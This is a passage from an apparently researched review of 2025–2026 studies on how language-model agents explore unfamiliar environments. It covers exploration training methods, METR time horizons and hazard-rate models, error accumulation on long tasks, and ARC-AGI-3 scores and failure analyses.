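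Lin and colleagues also counted how many new states the models visited after failing the first episode. The untrained model visited 1.64, the ordinary model 4.11 and ORBIT 4.69. Ordinary training produced most of the increase in exploration, which seems to contradict Ye and colleagues' result. The training tasks may explain the difference. In Minesweeper or Wordle, a player has to uncover hidden information to win even a single episode, so ordinary reward encourages exploring. In ALFWorld, a model can learn during training where things usually are and go straight there. If this explanation is right, single-episode reward discourages only exploration that doesn't help within the episode. ORBIT explored only a little more than the ordinary model, which suggests that its main advantage was in using what earlier episodes had revealed.

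Larger models gained more from ORBIT. Increasing model size from 4 to 8 to 14 billion parameters raised scores most in the third episode and hardly at all in the first. The researchers picked each model's best checkpoint by its third-episode score, so these results are somewhat better than ordinary use would give.

### TTExplore and agents stuck in loops

In ALFWorld, an agent must stand in front of an object before using it and can't carry two objects at once. An agent that breaks one of these rules may see only "Nothing happened". This reply is as uninformative as the "Order not found" message that misled Patel and colleagues' agents. The model expects a different result but gets no explanation, and often tries the same action again.

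*Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes TTExplore, a system with two models, an *actor* and a *thinker*. The actor takes the actions. After every six steps, the thinker reads the whole history, summarises progress, proposes a hidden rule that would explain recent failures, and writes a new plan into the actor's context.

A thinker is hard to train because a long attempt contains many thoughts but receives only one score. Each thought was therefore tested separately. A weak model took a few steps, the thinker wrote several alternative thoughts about that history, and a fixed actor continued from each one. A thought received a reward of 1 if the actor then made progress and 0 if it didn't. When more than six thoughts shared the final reward instead, training collapsed.

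The thinker was trained on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and tested on those two and three other text games, with scores from 0 to 100 that credit partial progress. The average score rose from 27.8 to 46.7 with the small Llama 3 as the actor, and from 40.9 to 54.3 with Qwen2.5-7B. The gains were much smaller in the unfamiliar games. Llama 3 gained an average of 33 points in the two training games and 9 in the other three. Qwen2.5-7B gained 24 and 6, and its score on one set of planning puzzles fell.

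The thinker's exploration added little once training had taught the actor a game's rules, because there was nothing left to discover. The researchers trained the Qwen actor on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld until it scored 97.8 and 83.1 without help, and adding the thinker then changed those scores by less than a point. On BabyAI, an unfamiliar game about following instructions in a grid, the thinker raised the same actor's score from 50.6 to 60.3, though it added little on the other two unfamiliar games.

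The method takes only 1.4 times as long as the actor alone. In a separate comparison, it scored 55.5, about the same as Reflexion, which took 4.7 times as long. Keeping the best of five independent attempts scored 66.3 but took 5 times as long. No attempt uses information from the others, so an operator who can reset the task and recognise the best result may gain more from extra attempts than from better reasoning by the agent, though many real actions can't be undone.

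### JAMEL and the memory of what has been tried

An agent that loses track of what it has tried can't avoid repeating itself. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) therefore train memory and exploration together in JAMEL, a system that explores web applications. A small vision-language model turns each past step into a vector, a list of numbers that takes the place of one token. A 7-billion-parameter model reads these vectors, followed by the current page, and chooses the next action. The memory is much shorter than a transcript, but people can't read or correct it.

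The researchers detect new behaviour by monitoring the application's program code. A step counts as novel if it runs any code that hasn't yet run in that session, so the agent can't collect reward by repeating itself. They let a general language model explore 86 applications, cut off each episode after its last novel step, and used ordinary supervised training, not reinforcement learning, to fine-tune their model to imitate the remaining 24,000 steps.

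On ten unseen applications, JAMEL took an average of 20.7 novel steps out of 50. Two other open systems of similar size, built to carry out tasks, averaged 8.4 and 5.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 19.9 with its full history in text, using about 18 times as many tokens, and 20.9 with screenshots. JAMEL got stuck on the shopping application Pinduoduo, where it kept trying to click items behind a pop-up window.

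The experiment doesn't show that training the two together is what helped. The small model that compresses each step stayed fixed, and the experiment didn't test the same exploration training with a different memory. JAMEL's score counts only new behaviour, and Tian and colleagues leave for future work whether this exploration helps an agent complete a task.

An agent can find a solution while exploring and still not use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in environments that contained complete solutions to their tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. On AppWorld, a set of simulated phone applications, they saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts and used it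 in fewer than 7%. The paper concludes that agents use their environment to fetch information they expect and seldom change their strategy when they find something else. It attributes this partly to the training data, and also to the available tools and the amount of computation. Some of the models may also have avoided the AppWorld command because it looked like cheating.

### How unfamiliar the tests were

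"Unseen" meant quite different things in these experiments. In LaMer, it meant a new kind of chore in a household game the model had already practised. An agent that can find an object and heat it needs little more than the location of the fridge to cool one. JAMEL's test applications were new, but they included shops and travel sites, as did the 96-application collection that supplied its training set.

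ORBIT's tests were further from its training, since one was a maze and the model had never practised one. The other, Mastermind, is closer to the training game Wordle, in which the player also works out a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. Both test games are well known and their prompts explain how to play, so the model did not have to discover what kind of game it was playing. It only had to find a route or a code, as the network in Dark Room had to find a square. Training on only five games makes the transfer more impressive, but two test games are a small sample.

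TTExplore comes closest to testing whether an agent can learn hidden rules, but most of its rules, such as having to walk up to a cupboard before opening it, are ones a person could guess from everyday life. None of the language models here were tested on rules like those in AdA's 2023 tasks, which AdA could not have learned from any text.

The training methods also fall short of the curiosity that Amayuelas and colleagues call for. LaMer, ORBIT and JAMEL reward success or novelty, so the network may or may not learn to predict its environment. TTExplore's thinker writes down a proposed rule, but its reward depends on the actor's progress, not on whether the rule is true.

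### From small models to frontier models

The trained models with published sizes all have 4 to 14 billion weights, and the weaknesses of small models don't reliably predict those of large ones. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of Ye and colleagues' checkpoints without being trained by their method, and its notes were the most useful. Anthropic has not published enough detail about the model's training to explain these results. Anthropic may have rewarded exploration directly, or Opus 4.5 may just be better at following an instruction to explore.

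The argument about incentives applies to models of any size, because training gives no credit to an attempt that earns no reward. It matters less when episodes are longer. An agent with thousands of actions in one attempt has time to test a tool, use what it learned and still succeed, so ordinary rewards can reinforce exploration that would take too many steps under a 50-step limit. Developers who train on long tasks may therefore get some of the benefit of LaMer without intending to.

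There is also some evidence that a strong model can lack this skill. Lin and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B trained with ORBIT matched OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, in average success on the maze and Mastermind. If a small model can do this after practice on five simple games, GPT-5.2 probably wasn't making full use of its earlier attempts. But the strongest models in any of these comparisons, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, and none of these studies applied the training to a model of that class, so it is unknown how much a frontier model of late 2026 would gain.

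## Long tasks and the point where agents stall, 2025–2026

Most of the practice games in LaMer and ORBIT hide one main thing, such as a word or the position of some mines. A project that takes a skilled person a day has many separate requirements, or *subtasks*, and an agent that can't work out one of them may fail the whole project. If the wholesaler asked the booking agent to move all its deliveries to a new system, the rule for numbering days would be one unfamiliar detail among dozens of routine steps.

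METR, a research non-profit, has published the best-known measurements of how often agents finish tasks of different lengths. Since 2025, researchers have argued about why agents fail to finish.

### METR's time horizon

METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which its curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

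In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR's current estimates, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, are about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

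Estimates below that ceiling are also imprecise. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval is wide because METR had too few long tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is by how many hours it takes a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Task length alone doesn't explain why agents fail. For tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models perceive the screen poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success and a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes.

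### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. This chance is its *hazard rate*. If it is constant, the probability of success on a task of length *t* is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t / T)

where *T* is the 50% time horizon. *T* works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, since every further stretch of that length halves the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

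The formula also predicts the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which gives 19 minutes at 80%. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or 51 seconds for this model.

Ord judged that this formula, which has one adjustable number, fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. He had not run a formal comparison and offered the formula as a starting point. He explained the fit by treating a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the whole task. If that is right, the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

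### The effective-evidence conjecture

Oliver Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, took up the subtask explanation in a post on the forum LessWrong in May 2026. He treats a task's length in human hours as a rough count of the somewhat challenging things it requires. In his version, the hazard rate *h* is the share of subtasks in a field that the agent can't complete, even after retrying and learning as it goes. The probability of completing a task with *n* subtasks is then

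P = (1 − h)ⁿ

and it falls to one half at

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − h)

which is close to 0.69 / *h* when *h* is small. Halving *h* therefore roughly doubles the number of subtasks an agent can get through half the time. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals means that *h* halves at the same intervals.

Sourbut's best guess about why *h* shrinks is that it depends on "the effective evidence available to the agent toward subtask solution strategy". This evidence could in principle be measured in bits, and the agent could get it from past learning or by exploring in context. An agent that has met very similar subtasks many times rarely goes far wrong, while one that has met only vaguely similar subtasks once or twice is likely to stall.

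Most of his argument is about training. Developers have trained their models on exponentially growing amounts of data. If the data *D* grows in proportion to e^(at) over time *t* while *h* shrinks in proportion to e^(−bt), then *h* is proportional to D^(−b/a), which is a power law. However, the two trends could coincide for other reasons, and the post reports no experiment that varies the evidence an agent gets from training or from exploration.

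Sourbut says he is uncertain. He notes that evidence and training data are both kinds of information, but doesn't want to conclude much from this without a clearer connection. He also says the theory doesn't readily explain why agents do better when they reason for longer. He expects longer reasoning to help with borderline subtasks, where an agent may recall and combine more of what it knows or choose better experiments.

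An invented example shows how much exploration could matter if the conjecture is right. Suppose 4% of the subtasks in some field are unfamiliar to an agent. It completes every familiar subtask correctly and fails every unfamiliar one that it doesn't learn on the spot.

| Unfamiliar subtasks it learns | h | Half-success length | Success on 100 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 17 subtasks | 2% |
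| Half | 2% | 34 subtasks | 13% |
| Three quarters | 1% | 69 subtasks | 37% |

Here *h* is the unfamiliar share multiplied by the fraction the agent fails to learn. Training that cut the unfamiliar share from 4% to 2% would double the half-success length, and so would exploration that halved the fraction the agent fails to learn. Bits of evidence from training and exploration add up within one subtask, as they did for the 16 numbering rules, but the two effects multiply across many subtasks.

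The example leaves out ordinary mistakes. If the agent that learns half of the unfamiliar subtasks also makes mistakes on 1% of all subtasks, its half-success length falls from 34 subtasks to 23. Even with all the missing knowledge, it would reach only 69. How much an agent can gain from learning on the spot therefore depends on how many of its failures come from missing knowledge.

### Telling missing knowledge from slips

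An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails because it lacks knowledge or because it makes occasional slips. For example, two agents could both average about 50% on tasks of 34 subtasks each, with a hazard rate of 2% per subtask. One lacks the knowledge for 2% of subtasks, so about half of the tasks contain at least one that it can't do. It fails those tasks on every run and completes the others on every run. The other agent knows how to do every subtask but has a 2% chance of slipping on each, so it completes any given task on about half of its runs.

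Running each task several times distinguishes an agent that lacks knowledge from one that slips. Over six runs, the agent that lacks knowledge passes all six or fails all six on every task. If the agent that slips has a 50% chance of passing each run, it gets six identical results on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5⁶).

METR runs each task six times independently. It reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips alone can't explain this, because even if the tasks' success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only two in seven tasks would give six identical results, compared with about two in three here.

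GPT-5 therefore had trouble with particular tasks, as the conjecture predicts. But an agent can fail the same task every time for reasons other than missing knowledge. The task may need reasoning that is beyond the model or more computation than the evaluator allows, or the task itself may be broken. Six successes don't prove that an agent never slips either, since one that succeeds 90% of the time will pass all six runs more than half the time.

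The tasks with mixed results are harder to interpret. An agent that lacks a rule may discover it in some runs and miss it in others, and its scores would then look the same as those of an agent that knows the rule but sometimes makes mistakes.

A better test is to check where the runs fail. Slips should be scattered across the task, while missing knowledge should stop the agent at the same subtask each time. The evaluator can then add the missing fact to the context, rerun the task, and compare the result with a run given an equally long but irrelevant text. If only the fact helps, the agent lacked knowledge. Patel and colleagues came close to this when they told their agent about the "#" in order numbers and its success rose sharply.

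METR publishes its raw data, so other researchers can count how often newer models get mixed results. The data can't show what would have happened if the agent had been given the missing fact.

### Whether the hazard falls during a task

Ord's formula assumes that an agent is as likely to fail late in a task as early in it. Hamilton (2026) tested this on METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. It adds one number, *k*, to Ord's formula:

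S(t) = (1/2)^((t / T)^k)

When *k* = 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. When *k* is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model. He estimated it at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted that his constant hazard rate was probably wrong and described the models' *k* values as clustering around 0.6. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but *k* had barely changed.

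The table shows what the formula gives for an agent and a person with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agent (k = 0.6) | Person (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a given 50% horizon, a lower *k* raises the success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. This makes very high reliability much harder to achieve. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes with a constant hazard (*k* = 1), but only about 37 seconds with a *k* of 0.6.

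We would expect a falling hazard if agents learn as they work. An agent that works out a tool's rules in the first hour can use them for the rest of the day. Hamilton similarly takes the result as a sign that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go. He thinks people have a lower *k* because someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later.

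But Hamilton's analysis compares success on tasks of different lengths. It doesn't measure when each run went wrong, so the "decline during a task" is an inference, and several other causes could produce the same curve.

Ord had already pointed out one of them in 2025, a mix of easier and harder tasks. Suppose that half of the tasks have a hazard of 1% per subtask and the other half 4%, and neither rate changes. The average hazard starts at 2.5%. After 50 subtasks, about 60% of the runs on the easier tasks are still going but only 13% of those on the harder ones, so the average hazard among the surviving runs has fallen to about 1.5%, although no agent has learned anything. The same mixing could explain the low *k* for people, since METR's human results combine people of different ability.

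Long tasks may also be easier per minute than short ones. Sourbut suggests that they may contain more repetition or offer more routes to the goal. If every task also begins with a hurdle, such as understanding the instructions, agents will have a higher average failure rate per minute on short tasks than on long ones.

Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, offers an account in which only the hardest subtask matters. A longer task is more likely to contain a very hard one. In his model, a task draws one random difficulty for each unit of its length *n*, and the agent draws *m* random numbers, where *m* represents its ability. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. All *n* + *m* numbers are equally likely to be the highest, so the probability of success is

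P = m / (m + n)

This is the same type of curve that METR fits. The apparent hazard is 1 / (*m* + *n*), which falls as tasks get longer, even though the model doesn't describe what happens during a task. The model also predicts the curve's steepness, which Hilton scales to 1. METR's early data gave values from 0.71 to 1.13 for AI models and 0.56 for people. Hilton notes that errors in the estimated task lengths would flatten the curve and lower these values. Ord replied that it would be more natural for an agent to face every subtask in turn, each with its own difficulty, than only the hardest.

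The existing data aren't enough to choose between these accounts. METR's type of curve fitted better for seven models, and the Weibull curve fitted better for the other seven. The two curves nearly coincide for tasks of medium length, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very different tasks of each length. Hamilton also warns that longer tasks in the data are generally harder, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate.

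One model's estimate of *k* reveals little, as Claude Opus 4.5 shows. Its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average, so Ord expected its *k* to be closer to the human value. The estimate was instead similar to those for other models, which puzzled him, and he suspected noise in the data.

### Errors that breed errors

Kwa and colleagues attributed the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes and better reasoning. An agent can improve in these ways without knowing more about its subtasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that required no knowledge they lacked.

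The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or exploration. With no step-by-step reasoning allowed, all but the two smallest models got the first turn right every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, although the smaller ones had the same information.

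The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so context length alone lowered their accuracy somewhat. More errors in the history lowered it further. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too made more mistakes when the history contained errors.

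Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue an error-filled record with more errors. Laskin and colleagues had used the same tendency in 2022, when their transformer, given a record of improvement, continued to improve.

Here the hazard rises during the task, but Hamilton's analysis suggests that it falls. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Sinha and colleagues followed individual runs of one simple task, while Hamilton compared many tasks, and differences in difficulty among them could hide a rising hazard. The METR agents can also often notice and repair a mistake, for example when a program fails to run.

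The effect is also a less likely explanation for failures in 2026 than in 2025. Models trained to reason before answering did not make more errors after seeing earlier ones, and they could carry out many more steps within a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at two steps, but its reasoning counterpart R1 managed about 200. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 1,000. All the models had the same evidence about each step, so this improvement came from carrying out known steps more reliably.

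This rules out the broadest form of the conjecture, that missing evidence explains every failure on a long task. Sourbut's narrower claim about what makes the difference on METR's tasks could still be true, because those tasks contain things an agent may not know.

### Familiar steps in longer chains

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tested agents on tasks closer to their usual work than looking up words. For their benchmark, HORIZON, they lengthened tasks on websites, in operating systems, in databases and with simulated robot arms, either by inserting extra steps or by joining separate tasks into one. For the website and operating-system tests, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly in a baseline run.

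GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 made 3,132 attempts and succeeded in 36.3% of them. Success fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length, which varied by field. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and then 7.4% as tasks got longer. If the second level had only doubled the work and failures were independent, its success rate would have been about 86% (0.926²).

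Agents can therefore fail at a chain of steps even when they can do each step separately. The size of the drop is less certain for the website and operating-system tasks, because a single successful run may have been lucky. Joining tasks also creates new work, such as choosing an order and keeping track of what remains. Sourbut allows for this by suggesting that coordination may count as a subtask, and a harder one in longer tasks. But if any failure to combine familiar steps can count as an unfamiliar coordination subtask, his theory becomes hard to disprove.

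Wang, Bai and colleagues used a language model to sort the 1,995 failures into seven types:

- **Environment:** something changed or went wrong outside the agent, or the agent didn't notice a change.
- **Instruction:** the request was unclear, or the agent missed part of it.
- **Planning error:** the agent chose the wrong steps, the wrong order or the wrong action.
- **False assumption:** the agent relied on something it hadn't checked.
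- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the agent stopped following an earlier instruction or using something it had learned.
- **Memory limitation:** the agent could no longer retain or retrieve all the information it needed.
- **History error accumulation:** an early mistake distorted later steps.

Planning errors were the most common type for both models, at 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Memory limitations caused 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's, while Claude had more trouble with the environment (32.5%). The mix also depended on the work. Planning errors made up 94.9% of the failures with robot arms and 36.7% of those in operating systems. (One caption in the paper gives the names of older models for the same counts, so it is not entirely certain which models these were.)

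The paper's seven error types don't include missing knowledge. The paper counts using the wrong format for a tool's input as a planning error, and inventing a function as a false assumption. The booking agent's call with 62 could be either. Some of the planning errors may therefore be gaps in knowledge, but the published figures don't show how many.

The language model labelled only 0.1% of the operating-system failures, and none elsewhere, as history error accumulation. This is weak evidence against self-conditioning, because the labelling may have missed it. The paper's rule for its worked examples is to choose the cause nearest to the point where a run goes wrong. If the language model followed the same rule, it would have recorded the latest bad step instead of the earlier mistakes that made that step more likely. Its labels matched a person's well on a sample of 40 failures (kappa 0.84,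 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Two people who labelled a sample of the same size agreed less with each other (kappa 0.61), so the boundaries between the types are not sharp.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent finds the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, but doesn't report it. Like other agents, it gets caught in a loop, leaving the page and returning to it until it reaches the limit of 60 steps. More exploration would not have helped, because the agent had already found the answer.

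### What would confirm or refute the conjecture

Effective evidence is useful as an explanation only if researchers can measure it without looking at whether the agent succeeded. Otherwise, they can explain any failure by saying that the agent had too little evidence. Sourbut himself expects it to be difficult to work out which training data is relevant to a given task.

Researchers can get around part of this difficulty by giving an agent two versions of the same long task, one with well-known tools and one with the same tools under new names and with new input rules. A person new to both should need about the same time for each. The conjecture predicts a higher *h* for the disguised version, with failures concentrated at the steps that use the changed rules. If agents did equally well on both versions without exploring, or failed as often at the unchanged steps as at the changed ones, lack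 of knowledge would not be the main obstacle.

In the invented example, learning half of the unfamiliar subtasks raises the half-success length from 17 to 34. Measuring the effect of exploration would require a separate comparison that holds the model, the tools and the number of actions fixed. One group of agents could try out the tools and read their error messages, while a second would be told only that a call had failed. A third group would receive the correct rules from the start, so its failures would have causes other than not knowing the rules, such as slips, poor planning or forgetting.

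Based on the conjecture, Sourbut also expects that vast amounts of practice in software and mathematics will do little to help future models in distant fields such as medical discovery or robot control. Agents' much shorter horizons when using a computer by sight are consistent with this prediction but don't confirm it, because poor visual perception would shorten them even if the agent knew exactly what to do.

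He also argued in May 2026 that developers would soon be unable to keep increasing their computing power and practice data so quickly, and that time horizons should then grow more slowly. If horizons kept doubling at the old pace after growth in relevant data had slowed, that would be evidence against his argument, unless models had also become better at learning from each example or from their own exploration. METR's chart can't yet show whether he is right, because the newest model on it had already reached the 16-hour ceiling when he made the prediction.

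## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Software tasks like METR's make it hard to separate what an agent finds out from what it already knew, because its training covers so much software. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of machine reasoning, tried to make a test that depends as little as possible on prior knowledge. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games with no instructions or stated goal. When the test launched on 25 March 2026, every AI model the foundation tested scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another that let it keep more of its earlier work.

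### The games and the people who tested them

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The launch prompt began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model is told which actions are available but has to work out what they do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning.

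The designers used only ideas people have without schooling, such as objects that persist and collide, simple geometry, gravity, and things that pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared the games with each other to check for overlap. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

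Every game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that even random moves sometimes solve. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones, so a player has to use what it learned before. Brute force had solved some of the 2025 preview games, so the designers now required that a million random moves fail to solve any level after the first.

The foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 semi-private, for testing commercial models through their developers' servers, and another 55 fully private for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

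About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed every level, so its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people solved each one. A typical person can't solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and players completed the game in 145 (42%) of them. All ten players finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

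### How a level becomes a score

The score counts actions and ignores thinking time. If *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number the AI took, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The game score is an average of the level scores in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed. The total is the average over all games. (The paper's formula squares the cap too, which would allow 1.32, but its text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15.)

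For example, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a public game called `ka59` in 37 actions and never finished the second. If the human baseline is 28 actions, its score for the first level is (28/37)² ≈ 0.57. That level has a weight of 1 out of a total of 28 across the game's seven levels, so the model's game score is 0.57/28, or about 2%, which agrees with the published 2.04%. If it had finished all seven levels at the same pace relative to the human baseline, it would have scored 57%.

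A model can therefore complete some levels and still score below 1% in total. If every hidden game had seven levels, a model could reach 0.5% by finishing the first level of about eight of the 55 games at human speed.

The human baseline has changed since the launch. In March, *h* came from the second-best of about ten first-time players, and a level score was capped at 1, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. In April, ARC Prize raised the cap to 1.15 and began using the median of the players who completed the level, so one unusually quick player no longer sets the baseline.

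momom2, a pseudonymous critic, compared the headline of 100% for humans and under 1% for AI to p-hacking, which means choosing an analysis to get a wanted result. Players who never finish a level don't affect its baseline, so the human score is 100% by definition. This is a fair objection to the headline, but it matters less when comparing one AI model with another, since the same baseline applies to both.

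### Scores from March to September

These are results on the semi-private games. The scores after March should all use the median baseline, the rule since April.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March, second-best human as baseline | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| April, the launch models rescored | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
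| By 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September, keeping only its own notes | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| 3 September, keeping its reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

Rescoring doubled Opus 4.6's score from 0.25% and moved the model into first place. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The new rules can't have caused the fall, because they use a slower human baseline and a higher cap, which can only raise a score.

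ARC Prize also changed the prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, inviting the model to carry information forward along with its action. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says that the six earlier models' scores were left unchanged because retesting them would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt may explain part of the rise to 1.5%, but the later increases came after the change. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort.

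A score of 99.9% on the hidden games leaves almost no room to show that a newer model is better. Outside teams report their own results on the public games on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. In late November, its newest ARC-AGI-3 entry was still a score of 100% from 29 July.

### How the spring models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why the models scored so low. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the results by hand. The staff found three common failures.

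In the most frequent failure, the agent observed something correctly but never built a correct *world model*, a working account of how the environment responds to actions. In `cd82`, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern in the corner. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 knew which key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen what the paint key did. It never connected the two facts, and it scored 0%.

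False analogies from training caused other failures. In `ls20`, the player carries a symbol around a map and changes it until it matches a target. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and also scored 0%. Across the replays, the models compared the games to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many others, and used up actions testing those games' rules. The booking agent made the same kind of mistake with its dates.

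Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that a click in `ka59` teleported the active character, but the first level was forgiving enough for it to win anyway. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes. The model kept clicking on the targets, and its earlier success seems to have strengthened its belief in teleporting.

The two models had somewhat different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In a game about reflections, it identified the mirror effect but kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5's standard runs did not include its reasoning, so this part of the analysis uses separate runs in which the model had to explain its reasoning, and it may have played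 differently in those.

In the bandit experiments, models often failed because they gathered too little evidence, but in ARC-AGI-3 they often already had the useful results in context. Sourbut's term "effective evidence" therefore has to mean what the agent can make of its observations, and in `cd82`, Opus 4.7 got very little from two correct observations. A wrong theory also led to worse exploration, because the model chose its next tests to fit that theory.

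### What GPT-6 Astra wrote down

By June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) had reported that Opus 4.8 interpreted the games as objects and systems, while its predecessor had interpreted them as pictures. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 went further, translating the games into algebra and working out equations for reflections.

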